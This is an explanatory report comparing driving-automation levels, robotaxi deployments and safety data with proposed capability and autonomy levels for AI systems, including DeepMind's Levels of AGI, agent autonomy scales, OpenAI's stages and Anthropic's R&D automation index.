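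The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets its own test for "self-driving" instead of using the levels. The manufacturer must intend the vehicle to travel autonomously, meaning that equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The vehicle must also be able to do this safely and legally. The government decides whether a vehicle passes, and its safety principles must be designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

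The bad Level 4 prototype fails this test because it is unsafe. The excellent Level 2 car also fails, because its maker expects the driver to keep watching. Parliament kept design intent as a requirement, but it added a performance standard and took the decision away from the manufacturer. Officials therefore have to judge whether a vehicle is safe enough, which SAE's committee never had to do.

The Act also makes a company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. The person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, is not guilty of an offence because of that driving, but must still respond if the vehicle signals them to take over. The Act lets ministers restrict words such as "self-driving" in advertising, which would have mattered in Tesla's dispute with the DMV. When the government set out its timetable, it expected the whole scheme to be in force in the second half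 of 2027.

### Driverless services in late 2026

With BMW and Mercedes-Benz retreating from Level 3, most of the growth above Level 2 is in Level 4 taxis. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). It now operates in 15 metropolitan areas. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars and 860 square kilometres around San Francisco, but only a few dozen cars in Denver. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, based on the state regulator's data. Waymo drove nearly half of its miles there without a passenger.

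Waymo's recent trouble on freeways illustrates the limits of Level 4. On 5 November three of its taxis entered a section of Route 101 closed for construction, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California DMV amended Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off freeways (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them. It had already recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June over construction zones and about 3,000 in December 2025 for passing stopped school buses, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It also paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets.

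The taxis are still at Level 4 because the DMV's order changed only where they may drive. Under J3016, a Level 4 feature is expected to keep itself within its operational design domain. A taxi that drives into a closed work zone has therefore either left its domain without stopping or failed to handle something within it, and neither failure lowers its level. The DMV could act quickly because a Level 4 service needs a permit. Tesla had told the DMV that its city-driving feature could not recognise construction zones, but because the feature was at Level 2, the driver was responsible for handling them.

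Tesla removed the safety staff from its taxis in Austin in January 2026 and later started small services in Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, Miami and Orlando, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*. People still drive its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area because it lacks permits for a driverless service. The Cybercab without a steering wheel or pedals has carried the public in Austin since September and in Dallas since 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

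By mid-November, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on Texas's register of automated vehicles and Waymo had 1,321. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) warns that a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. AutoGuide reports that Tesla limits its driverless rides to low-speed streets and parking lots.

Waymo and Tesla both use remote staff. Waymo says that its staff answer questions from a car while it continues to drive itself, which J3016 would class as remote assistance. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from the critical newsletter Motorhead (2026), counts five interventions by Tesla's remote operators in recent crash reports and questions the company's claim to Level 4. The number of interventions does not show whether the claim is true, because the claim fails if the cars relied on the operators for the fallback, but not if each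 car had already stopped safely by itself.

Other companies are at earlier stages or operate in other countries. Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in Las Vegas, and by the end of 2025 Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide were running driverless taxis in Chinese cities. Waymo planned to begin tests in Germany with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). No company has a credible claim to Level 5. Trouble with construction zones alone would disqualify Waymo's taxis, because ordinary drivers get through those zones every day.

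### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The largest body of evidence on safety comes from Waymo itself. The company compares crashes on trips without a human driver with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, and counts every crash regardless of fault. The latest figures cover about 271 million miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The last two columns below are approximations derived from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

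| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,030 | 185 |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | 357 | 435 | 78 |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Researchers from outside the company have also reviewed parts of the work, according to Quartz (2026). An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same places and years. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall, but in Austin its rate was higher than that of human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). An average over several cities may therefore be a poor predictor of the crash rate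 in a new one.

The comparison applies to city driving and provides little evidence about freeways. Quartz notes that the cars stay on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and an earlier edition of Waymo's figures used human crash rates for surface streets. The results also reflect the whole service, including its remote staff and its decisions about when to suspend rides. The average human driver is a fairly easy standard, since the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo says it cannot yet make a reliable comparison for crashes that change a car's speed by less than 1 mile an hour, which make up 45% of its reported crashes.

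Deaths are too rare to compare, since American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatalities per 100 million miles, or only about three in 271 million miles. Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has also argued that a good average does not excuse particular kinds of dangerous driving. The DMV took a similar view in November. Road workers have good reason to care more about whether Waymo's cars stay out of their work zones than about the company's overall record, even if that record is excellent.

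Tesla has much less data. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), its first safety report covers 3.1 million driverless miles with no injuries, and Tesla would expect human drivers to have 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. If that estimate were right, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of having no injury crashes. But the estimate is Tesla's own, the cars mostly drove slowly, and AutoGuide points out that the figures leave out all miles with a safety monitor or test driver aboard.

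### Critics of the levels

In *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, who study technology and society, argued that the scale encourages people to imagine steady progress towards a car that needs no people, and draws attention away from the conditions in which a system works and the people it still depends on. Waymo's use of remote staff and mapped streets fits this criticism well, as does its freeway ban, which affected thousands of riders but didn't change the cars' level.

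Koopman's criticism is more practical. He has complained that a company can escape the rules for testing autonomous vehicles by declaring its system Level 2, even if it is asking drivers to supervise something close to a Level 4 prototype. He proposed replacing the levels with four modes, defined by who is responsible for safety. In assistive mode, the person drives with some help from the car. In supervised mode, the car drives while the person watches it. In autonomous mode, the person has no responsibility for the driving. The fourth mode, testing, requires a trained safety driver. Such a prototype would fall under the testing mode, where regulators could demand proper supervision regardless of what level its maker was aiming for. This would not be hard to apply, because a regulator can more easily see whether a company is still developing a system than judge the company's intentions.

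In 2023 Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, proposed four categories for consumers, based on whether a driver must watch the road and hold the wheel: eyes-on and hands-on, eyes-on and hands-off, eyes-off, and no driver. Mobileye added that an accurate description also needs the domain and the car's ability to stop safely by itself. Buyers can understand these terms without reading the 41-page J3016 standard. Mobileye sells hands-off systems and benefits from a category that sets them apart, but its proposal does address a weakness of J3016, whose Level 2 covers both a simple lane-centring feature and a system that turns left across city traffic.

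The unofficial label "Level 2+" is meant to mark the same distinction, but unlike Mobileye's terms, it contains no instruction for the driver. A buyer could easily take the plus sign to mean they need to pay less attention, which is not true of any Level 2 system.

The best defence of SAE's levels is that they serve a narrower purpose than critics want. They define who is supposed to do what, which drivers, insurers and courts all need to know. If the levels depended on performance, a car might change level after a software update or a run of bad luck, and its user might not know whether to watch the road. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* also describes the standard as having changed with its field, most recently to cover fleet operations and remote assistance centres.

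This defence works for the definitions, but less well for how people use them. SAE International lists "answering questions of scope" for laws and regulations among the purposes of J3016. When a legislature uses this descriptive scale to decide who needs a permit, manufacturers gain a reason to choose one classification over another. Legislators could avoid much of this by using J3016 to define roles and setting separate rules for testing and safety, as the UK has partly done.

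### Level 5 as a goal

Level 5 requires only what a typical driver can manage, so its definition does not rule it out. But a developer could never prove that its car had reached Level 5, because it could never test every road and condition. The remaining work also becomes less profitable. Once a taxi company covers most of a country's cities, each additional mountain road or snowy village costs money to add and brings in few passengers.

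For most purposes, expanding a Level 4 system's domain is therefore a better goal. Progress can be measured as the share of people's trips that the system can complete at a given standard of safety. Someone who makes three trips a day would be left without transport about once a week if the system covered 95% of them, and about once every five weeks at 99%. This might matter little to someone with a driving licence, who could drive instead.

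If a car cannot make one trip in a hundred, a person who cannot drive may need that trip to reach a hospital in a storm. The same limit will soon affect some car owners too. Tesla has invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990 and plans the first deliveries for December in the Texas cities where its taxis operate. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so its owner cannot take over when it reaches the edge of its domain, as the owner of a Level 4 car with a steering wheel can.

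## Capability levels for AI by performance and generality

The driving levels all grade the same task, but in *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, November 2023), eight researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels that could apply to any AI system. They hoped that these, like the driving levels, would provide a common language for comparing systems, assessing risks and measuring progress. One of the researchers, Shane Legg, had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" two decades earlier.

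"Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI" defines capability levels that combine generality with performance, measured against people. It defines a separate set of levels for autonomy, so a system's capability rating does not depend on whether people let it act alone.

### Six principles

Morris and colleagues examined nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. The first is that a definition should depend on what a system can do rather than how it does it. Some earlier definitions required a machine to resemble the brain or to be conscious. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, so nobody could tell whether a system met a definition that required it. Language models perform well without learning as people do, which suggests that AGI need not resemble the brain.

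A definition should also require both generality and performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because they could handle a huge range of topics and tasks in several languages. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality was crucial, but thought a model that could write code or do maths without being reliably correct did not yet perform well enough.

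"Levels of AGI" measures AI on cognitive tasks, meaning non-physical ones. AI lags behind in physical work, and most earlier definitions left it out. The paper treats physical skills as making a system more general but does not require them, though a system may turn out to need a body to learn some things about the world. It does require metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill and knowing when to ask a person for help.

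A system qualifies for a level by showing that it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone uses it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and Morris and colleagues objected that this implies someone must deploy the system before it counts as AGI. A law that stopped hospitals from using an excellent diagnostic system, for example, would not make the system less capable.

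"Levels of AGI" recommends tests with ecological validity, meaning that they resemble the real situations they are supposed to represent. The tasks should be ones people value, including for social or artistic reasons, even if they are hard to score automatically. A multiple-choice law exam is easy to mark, but advising a tenant who faces eviction is closer to what lawyers do.

The last principle is to define stages on a path instead of a single endpoint, and they cited J3016 as a precedent. Stages allow rival definitions to coexist on their scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's version of AGI is at Level 1, Legg's is at about Level 2, and OpenAI's fits Level 4 better. Two people can therefore agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they set the threshold at different levels.

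### The levels and their examples

A system at the 90th percentile does a task at least as well as 90% of the comparison group. From Level 2 upwards, that group is adults who have the relevant skill, such as people literate and fluent in English for a written English task. Morris and colleagues chose the examples in the table. Most of the years are when the publications they cited came out, so the chess computer Deep Blue is dated 2002, although it played its famous match in 1997.

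| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU (1971) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini (all 2023) |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant (2023); Watson; Jigsaw's detectors of abusive comments (2022); PaLI, which answers questions about images (2023); the best language models on some tasks, such as short essays | Not yet achieved |
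| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly (2023); the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 (2022) | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (2002); the Go program AlphaGo (2016 and 2017) | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins (2021); the game programs AlphaZero (2018) and Stockfish (2023) | Artificial superintelligence, not yet achieved |

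"Levels of AGI" used the label "Not yet achieved" as of September 2023, when it was written, and January 2024, when it was updated. The paper describes its placements as approximate, based on published descriptions and first-hand experience of the systems. For instance, it rates DALL-E 2 no higher than Expert because the system sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, although it made better pictures than most people can draw. The paper does not explain why it places Deep Blue and AlphaGo only at Level 4 when both beat world-class champions. One plausible reason is that each lost at least one game in its best-known match.

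The levels are unevenly spaced. Level 1 covers performance from that of an unskilled person to just below that of the median skilled person. A system worse than an unskilled person has no level, because Level 0 means there is no AI. Level 5, the highest, means outperforming all humans, so Stockfish will stay at Level 5 however much stronger it becomes.

Level 5 is also hard to establish by testing. If one skilled person in a hundred can beat a system, a random sample of 100 skilled people has a 37% chance of including nobody who can, and the system would look superhuman. Legg and another of the eight, Allan Dafoe, later helped to write *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which instead describes superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people.

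Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position*. Its abstract no longer mentions the levels of driving automation, though it still offers "a common language". In September 2025 they renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" without changing its percentile, so "Virtuoso AGI" in an older document means the same thing as "Exceptional AGI" in a newer one.

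### One system with ten scores

In *Levels of AGI*, a short summary of the original paper, Morris (2024) expects that AGI systems will typically perform better at some tasks than others. Giving such a system a single rating therefore requires a rule for combining its scores. Under the original rule, a system must reach a level on "most" cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some.

Suppose that testers give an invented system ten tasks and compare it with skilled adults on each.

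| Task | Percentile | Level on this task |
|---|---|---|
| Solving competition maths problems | 99.7 | Exceptional |
| Finding errors in software | 99.2 | Exceptional |
| Translating a contract | 97 | Expert |
| Summarising medical research | 96 | Expert |
| Writing a short essay | 94 | Expert |
| Preparing a tax return | 91 | Expert |
| Planning a week of deliveries | 78 | Competent |
| Teaching fractions to a beginner | 63 | Competent |
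| Learning an unfamiliar game | 55 | Competent |
| Following an assembly diagram | 20 | Emerging |

The overall rating depends on the rule.

| Rule | Deciding score | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Worst task | 20 | Level 1, Emerging |
| Level reached on at least nine tasks | 55 | Level 2, Competent |
| Level reached on at least six tasks | 91 | Level 3, Expert |
| Median task (halfway between 94 and 91) | 92.5 | Level 3, Expert |

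The same ten scores produce three different levels depending on the meaning of "most", which could reasonably be six tasks or nine. Morris and colleagues declined to set a figure. They expected it to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are also uneven and people still count as generally intelligent. They also said that a system fails to reach a level if it cannot adequately do "several" tasks that people typically can. The invented system misses the Expert mark on four tasks and the Competent mark on only one, so they would probably rate it Competent.

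In a later paper, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) write that the "floor" of a system's general capability determines its level, and they associate AGI with a floor across all skills. Read literally, this is the worst-task rule, which gives the invented system a lower level, Emerging. The paper is about jagged ability, where a system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. To address this, they recommend publishing a system's ability profile along with its level.

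One way to place a model on the scale is to subtract the human average from its score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 13.20 on a mathematics contest where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so it was (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5, or 1.99, standard deviations above the average. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8, so it was 1.02 standard deviations below the average. If human scores follow a bell curve, the model was in about the top 3% on the contest, which would make it Expert at that task, and the bottom 16% on the puzzles, which would make it Emerging.

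Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 standard deviations above the human average on the contest and 0.47 above it on the puzzles. On these two tests alone, the worst-task rule would move Gemini from Emerging to Competent in one generation. Morris and colleagues offered the numbers only to illustrate the method. They compared Gemini with people they call experts on the contest, but with people in general on the puzzles.

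Testers can also change a rating, even when the system stays the same, by dividing tasks differently. Suppose they split the assembly diagrams in the invented example into furniture, wiring and plumbing, and the system scores 20 on each. With twelve tasks instead of ten, the median falls to 84.5, so the system's rating under the median rule drops from Expert to Competent. Only nine of the twelve scores are now at 50 or above, so its rating under a rule that requires 90% of tasks drops from Competent to Emerging.

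The best rule depends on what the rating is for. A "most" rule describes the system's usefulness fairly well if an employer can pass the diagrams, its one weakness, to a colleague. If the system has to complete a long job alone, one weak step may ruin the job, so the worst task matters more. But the worst-task rule becomes harder to meet as tasks are added to the test. A system with a 99% chance of being Competent on each of 200 unrelated tasks would have only a 13% chance of being Competent on all of them.

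### Which tasks count

Morris and colleagues say they have not settled which tasks make up generality, what share of them a system must pass, or whether some are compulsory. Because nobody can list every task a general system might do, they proposed, but did not build, a "living benchmark", a test to which people keep adding tasks.

More than two years later, a Google DeepMind group that includes Morris, Dafoe and Legg replaced the open set of tasks with ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). They found large gaps in the existing tests, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced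 a public competition to build the missing tests.

Ten faculties are easier to cover than an endless list of tasks, but they are further from the tasks people value. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how a score on each faculty relates to real work. Their framework gives a profile across the faculties instead of a single level. Still, they single out systems that beat the median person on all ten and systems that reach the 99th percentile on all ten, so whether a system fits either description depends on its weakest faculty.

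Definitions also differ on whether physical work counts. A system could be an Expert AGI under the 2023 definition and be unable to do most of a nurse's shift, because the definition covers writing up notes but not lifting a patient. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also leaves out physical abilities, because it measures the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. The list by Burnell and colleagues, however, includes motor control, such as moving a robot's joints, as a form of generating outputs. Either choice is defensible, but a reader who takes "general" to include cooking and plumbing will misunderstand a rating that leaves them out.

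The split between "narrow" and "general" is crude as well. A system that does 40% of office tasks expertly and fails at the rest doesn't clearly fit either category. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), treat generality as a matter of degree, and according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they propose five levels of it. Five levels would describe the office system better but would add three more boundaries that could be disputed.

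### Which people to compare with

Comparing a system with all adults instead of skilled adults can affect its level more than the rule for combining scores does. Suppose that 2% of adults can translate legal Finnish into English. A system that matches the median translator in this group is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, which is Competent. Among all adults, it would be at the 99th percentile, which is Exceptional, because it beats the 98% who cannot do the task and half of those who can.

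Burnell and colleagues propose using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma, as the standard. For specialised work, this is much easier to meet than a standard based on skilled adults, but the two are about the same for things nearly everyone can do, such as recognising a face. A 2023 level and a 2026 percentile are therefore not comparable, even though Morris, Dafoe and Legg worked on both.

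Because the comparison group changes with every task, hardly any person would qualify as Competent at a general level either, if "most tasks" includes many specialised skills. A good accountant, for example, is unlikely to match the median translator at translation, the median programmer at programming and the median teacher at teaching. *Levels of AGI* defines AGI as being at least as capable as "a human" at most tasks, but its Competent level comes closer to requiring the abilities of many specialists combined.

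To avoid this, *A Definition of AGI* uses the abilities of a well-educated individual as its standard, not the combined knowledge of all such people. Even a profile of ordinary faculties can be demanding. If scores on the ten faculties listed by Burnell and colleagues were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The proportion would be higher in practice because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but most people would still be below the median on at least one faculty.

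### How much help is allowed

The 2023 paper leaves open whether AI systems should be compared with people with or without tools. In its driving example, modern drivers have automatic braking and other aids, so comparing a self-driving car with an unaided driver would not show much about whether it improves on what is already on the road.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole AI system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because developers often keep its inner workings secret. The system includes the harness, which is the software that gives the model a task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. They accept the awkward consequence that a model then seems more intelligent in a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also defeat the purpose of a test, since a system that answers history questions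 by searching the web is being tested on its searching and not its memory. The researchers conclude that the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools.

Two months earlier, the jaggedness paper by Morris and colleagues had made the opposite simplification by comparing the model alone with unaided people. Morris, Dafoe and Burnell worked on both papers. Both methods are legitimate, but they can put the same model at different levels.

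A system's performance also depends on the user's skill. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 Expert but suggested that it might be only Competent in practice, because most people found it hard to write prompts that produced its best work. Their principle of judging a system by its potential supports the higher rating, based on the best results a specialist can get, while their principle of ecological validity supports the lower one, based on what ordinary users get.

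### Comparison with the driving levels

| | Driving levels (J3016) | Levels of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| What a level grades | How person and system divide the driving | How well a system performs compared with people |
| Tasks | One task with six defined subtasks | An open set of non-physical tasks |
| Conditions | A stated domain at Levels 1 to 4 | None stated |
| Basis for a level | The manufacturer's design | Test results, for which no agreed test exists |
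| Highest level | Drives wherever a typical driver could | Outperforms everyone at a wide range of tasks |

A driver who knows that a feature is at Level 2 knows to watch the road, but an office manager can't tell from the rating "Expert AGI" how often to check an assistant's work. The assistant may need checking on every task or on none, depending on its weak spots and how serious a mistake would be. The paper's autonomy levels are closer to J3016 because they describe how a person and an AI system share the work.

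The two scales are easy to confuse at their highest levels. Morris and colleagues say that a car at driving Level 5 would probably also be at Level 5 on their scale, as Superhuman Narrow AI. In a footnote they allow that Level 4 is arguable, but suspect that the public will accept self-driving cars only if they are superhuman. This is a prediction about public opinion, whereas J3016 sets no maximum accident rate for Level 5. A car that met the J3016 definition but drove only as well as the median driver would be Competent on the performance scale.

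Waymo's taxis, by contrast, have a lower level of driving automation, but their injury record is much better than that of average human drivers. That record does not translate directly into a percentile, because a minority of bad drivers raises the average crash rate. A car can therefore beat the average without beating half of all drivers.

Like the AGI levels, J3016 does not certify anything, but a carmaker can assign a J3016 level correctly by consulting its own design. An AI company that calls its system an Expert AGI is making a claim about test results, and it can choose the tasks, the comparison group, the tools and the rule for combining scores. A regulator would have to fix all four, and the edition of the test, before it could use the label to decide who gets a licence. The edition matters because a system that passed a living benchmark in March might fail in June after testers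 added new tasks. Britain faced a smaller version of this problem with self-driving cars, and Parliament dealt with it by writing a separate safety test into law.

Morris and colleagues modeled their levels on J3016 because it had made discussions of policy and progress clearer, and they argued that AI needed something similar. They did not present the levels as a certification. The framework has been fairly successful at clarifying discussion. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes it as gaining popularity and says that separating breadth from depth helps to clarify arguments about AGI. J3016 also began as a vocabulary, and its committee spent years replacing imprecise terms. One important improvement on the older scales is that the AI levels grade capability and autonomy separately. This avoids the confusion that Bradshaw and colleagues found in "levels of autonomy"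 and allows for a very capable system that its owner keeps under close control.

Developers could describe capability levels more precisely by stating a domain with each level, as J3016 does. For example, other people could check the claim that a system is "expert at translating German contracts, compared with practising translators, with a dictionary but no web search." Morris and colleagues made a similar recommendation in 2023, suggesting that the documentation for each major model list the model's levels on different tasks.

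## Levels of autonomy for AI agents and AI research

Suppose a furniture shop uses one of the best language models to draft replies to refund requests. A clerk reads every draft and decides what to send, so the model has very little autonomy. A toy shop uses a twenty-line program that issues a refund whenever a message contains the word "broken" and the item cost less than £10. Nobody checks the refunds until the end of the month. The program can't understand a sentence, but it has much more autonomy than the model. Both shops may have chosen well, since a wrong refund costs the toy shop a few pounds and the furniture shop the price of a sofa.

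The model would rank far above the program on the performance levels, but it ranks far below it on a scale of autonomy. Researchers have drawn up several autonomy scales for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions, such as running code or filling in web forms. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also began to grade how much of its own research it hands over to them.

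### The AI's role and the user's role

Morris and colleagues proposed six autonomy levels alongside their performance levels, and named them after the AI's role in a person's work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, has five levels, named after the user's role.

| Level | Morris and colleagues: the AI's role | Feng and colleagues: the user's role |
|---|---|---|
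| 0 | No AI: the person does everything | No such level |
| 1 | Tool: does routine sub-tasks while the person controls the whole task | Operator: directs every action |
| 2 | Consultant: does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Collaborator: plans and works with the agent, and can take over at any point |
| 3 | Collaborator: works with the person as an equal | Consultant: gives expertise and preferences when the agent, which leads, asks for them |
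| 4 | Expert: leads the work, with guidance or some help from the person | Approver: steps in only if the agent fails, reaches a risky point or needs permission |
| 5 | Agent: acts with full autonomy | Observer: can read the agent's logs and press an emergency off switch |

The names are easy to confuse. "Consultant" refers to the AI on the first scale, where it marks a fairly low level of autonomy, and to the user on the second, where it marks a fairly high one. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's former web-browsing agent, Operator, at Level 2, where the user is a collaborator rather than an operator.

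Morris and colleagues classify a grammar checker as a tool and a model that summarises documents on request as a consultant. A chess program that someone trains with is a collaborator, and a system that helps scientists work out how proteins fold is an expert. Their example of Level 5 is an autonomous personal assistant, which they still described as "not yet unlocked" in the September 2025 edition of their paper.

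They use "unlocked" to mean that AI has become capable enough for people to use it successfully in that role. They expect full autonomy to need an Exceptional AGI or a superintelligence, while an Emerging AGI is probably enough for a consultant. A narrow system would probably have to be Expert to fill the consultant role. A general system can fill it with a lower rating because its abilities are uneven, and people can use it for the tasks it does well.

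An AI system's capability makes a level of autonomy possible, but people may have good reasons to choose a lower level. Morris and colleagues point out that even when Level 5 cars are common, learners and driving examiners will still need cars they can drive themselves.

The toy shop's program is hard to place on the scale by Morris and colleagues. It acts without anyone's approval, as a Level 5 system would, but they say Level 5 also implies an AI that acts as people intend without constant oversight and knows when to consult them. The program does neither, so placing a system at their top level partly means judging its competence. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, the program is at Level 5, because its owner can read the payment log and switch it off but has no other part in the work.

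The agents that Feng and colleagues classify also show that autonomy is separate from capability. The researchers put Devin, a commercial programming agent, at Level 4, and Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, at Level 5. Voyager can safely have more autonomy because its mistakes affect only a game.

Feng and colleagues' levels are also fairly easy to check, since they correspond to controls that a user either has or lacks. At Level 2, user and agent share a view of the progress, and at Level 4 the user may set the conditions under which the agent must ask permission. An outsider can look for these controls in the product, whereas a car's J3016 level depends on what its designers were relying on. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts the five roles and calls for stricter controls at the higher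 levels.

But people don't always use the controls they have. A programmer who gets two hundred permission requests a day may soon approve them all without reading them. In that case, an agent designed for Level 4 is operating at Level 5. Feng and colleagues list disengaged users and meaningless approvals among the open problems at Level 4. The lumberjack effect suggests that such a user would also be slow to recover when something went wrong.

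Other scales use "autonomy" to mean something different. *Defining AI Agents* includes a scale on which "restricted autonomy" means carrying out a single automated task, "partial autonomy" means a range of tasks and "full autonomy" means all tasks without oversight. This scale mostly measures generality, which helps explain why the survey reports no fully autonomous agents in operation, even though Feng and colleagues had already put Voyager at their top level. Voyager plays one game without supervision, so it is fully autonomous only if the definition doesn't also require it to do every other task.

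### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a list of five stages on the way to AGI. OpenAI's executives placed the company at the first stage and close to the second.

| Stage | What the AI can do | What the stage grades |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | Converse in ordinary language | Capability |
| 2: Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as a highly educated person | Capability |
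| 3: Agents | Take actions for a user, possibly for days | Capability and autonomy |
| 4: Innovators | Help to invent things | Capability |
| 5: Organizations | Do the work of a whole organisation | Capability, and probably autonomy |

The list switches from ability to autonomy at the third stage and back to ability at the fourth. Suppose a chemist asks a model for a better battery electrolyte and it designs one that works. The model has reached the fourth stage, but if it can only answer questions, it has not reached the third. The driving levels avoid this problem because each one builds on the one below.

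A company can also move a model from the second stage to the third without improving it, by giving it a web browser and permission to use it, and can move it back by withdrawing the permission. Someone who reads that a company has "reached stage 3" therefore can't tell whether its model improved or its managers became more willing to let it act.

The order makes more sense as a plan for products. An agent that works for days has to solve problems along the way, so it was reasonable to expect good reasoners first. But this is a forecast of what a company will build, and a system that gains these abilities in a different order is hard to place on the list. The fifth stage is also vague about who is in charge. An AI could do all the work of an insurance company with a board of people setting its policy and approving every large payment, or with no board at all.

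### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic grades the autonomy of its models because they increasingly help build their successors. AI researchers call the full version of this process recursive self-improvement, and many expect it to speed up progress greatly. It would also give people less chance to notice mistakes.

The scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks. Its tasks for computer scientists are too broad to be much use for AI R&D, so Epoch AI made its own list of more than sixty tasks at a leading AI company, such as watching a training run for problems. It then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automated it.

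Anthropic used this scale, with levels labelled AL0 to AL5, for a prototype it calls the R&D Automation Index. The last column below applies the levels to an invented case in which somebody has to find out why a training run has slowed down.

| Level | What the AI does | The slow training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0: Not used | Nothing | An engineer reads the logs alone |
| AL1: Marginal | Helps occasionally, without changing how people work | The engineer asks it what an error code means |
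| AL2: Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | It writes a script to plot the speed of each machine, and the engineer does the diagnosis |
| AL3: Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction; a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together | It tests two causes that the engineer suspects |
| AL4: Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks it to find and fix the problem, and approves the repair |
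| AL5: Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | It notices the slowdown, repairs the fault and restarts the run |

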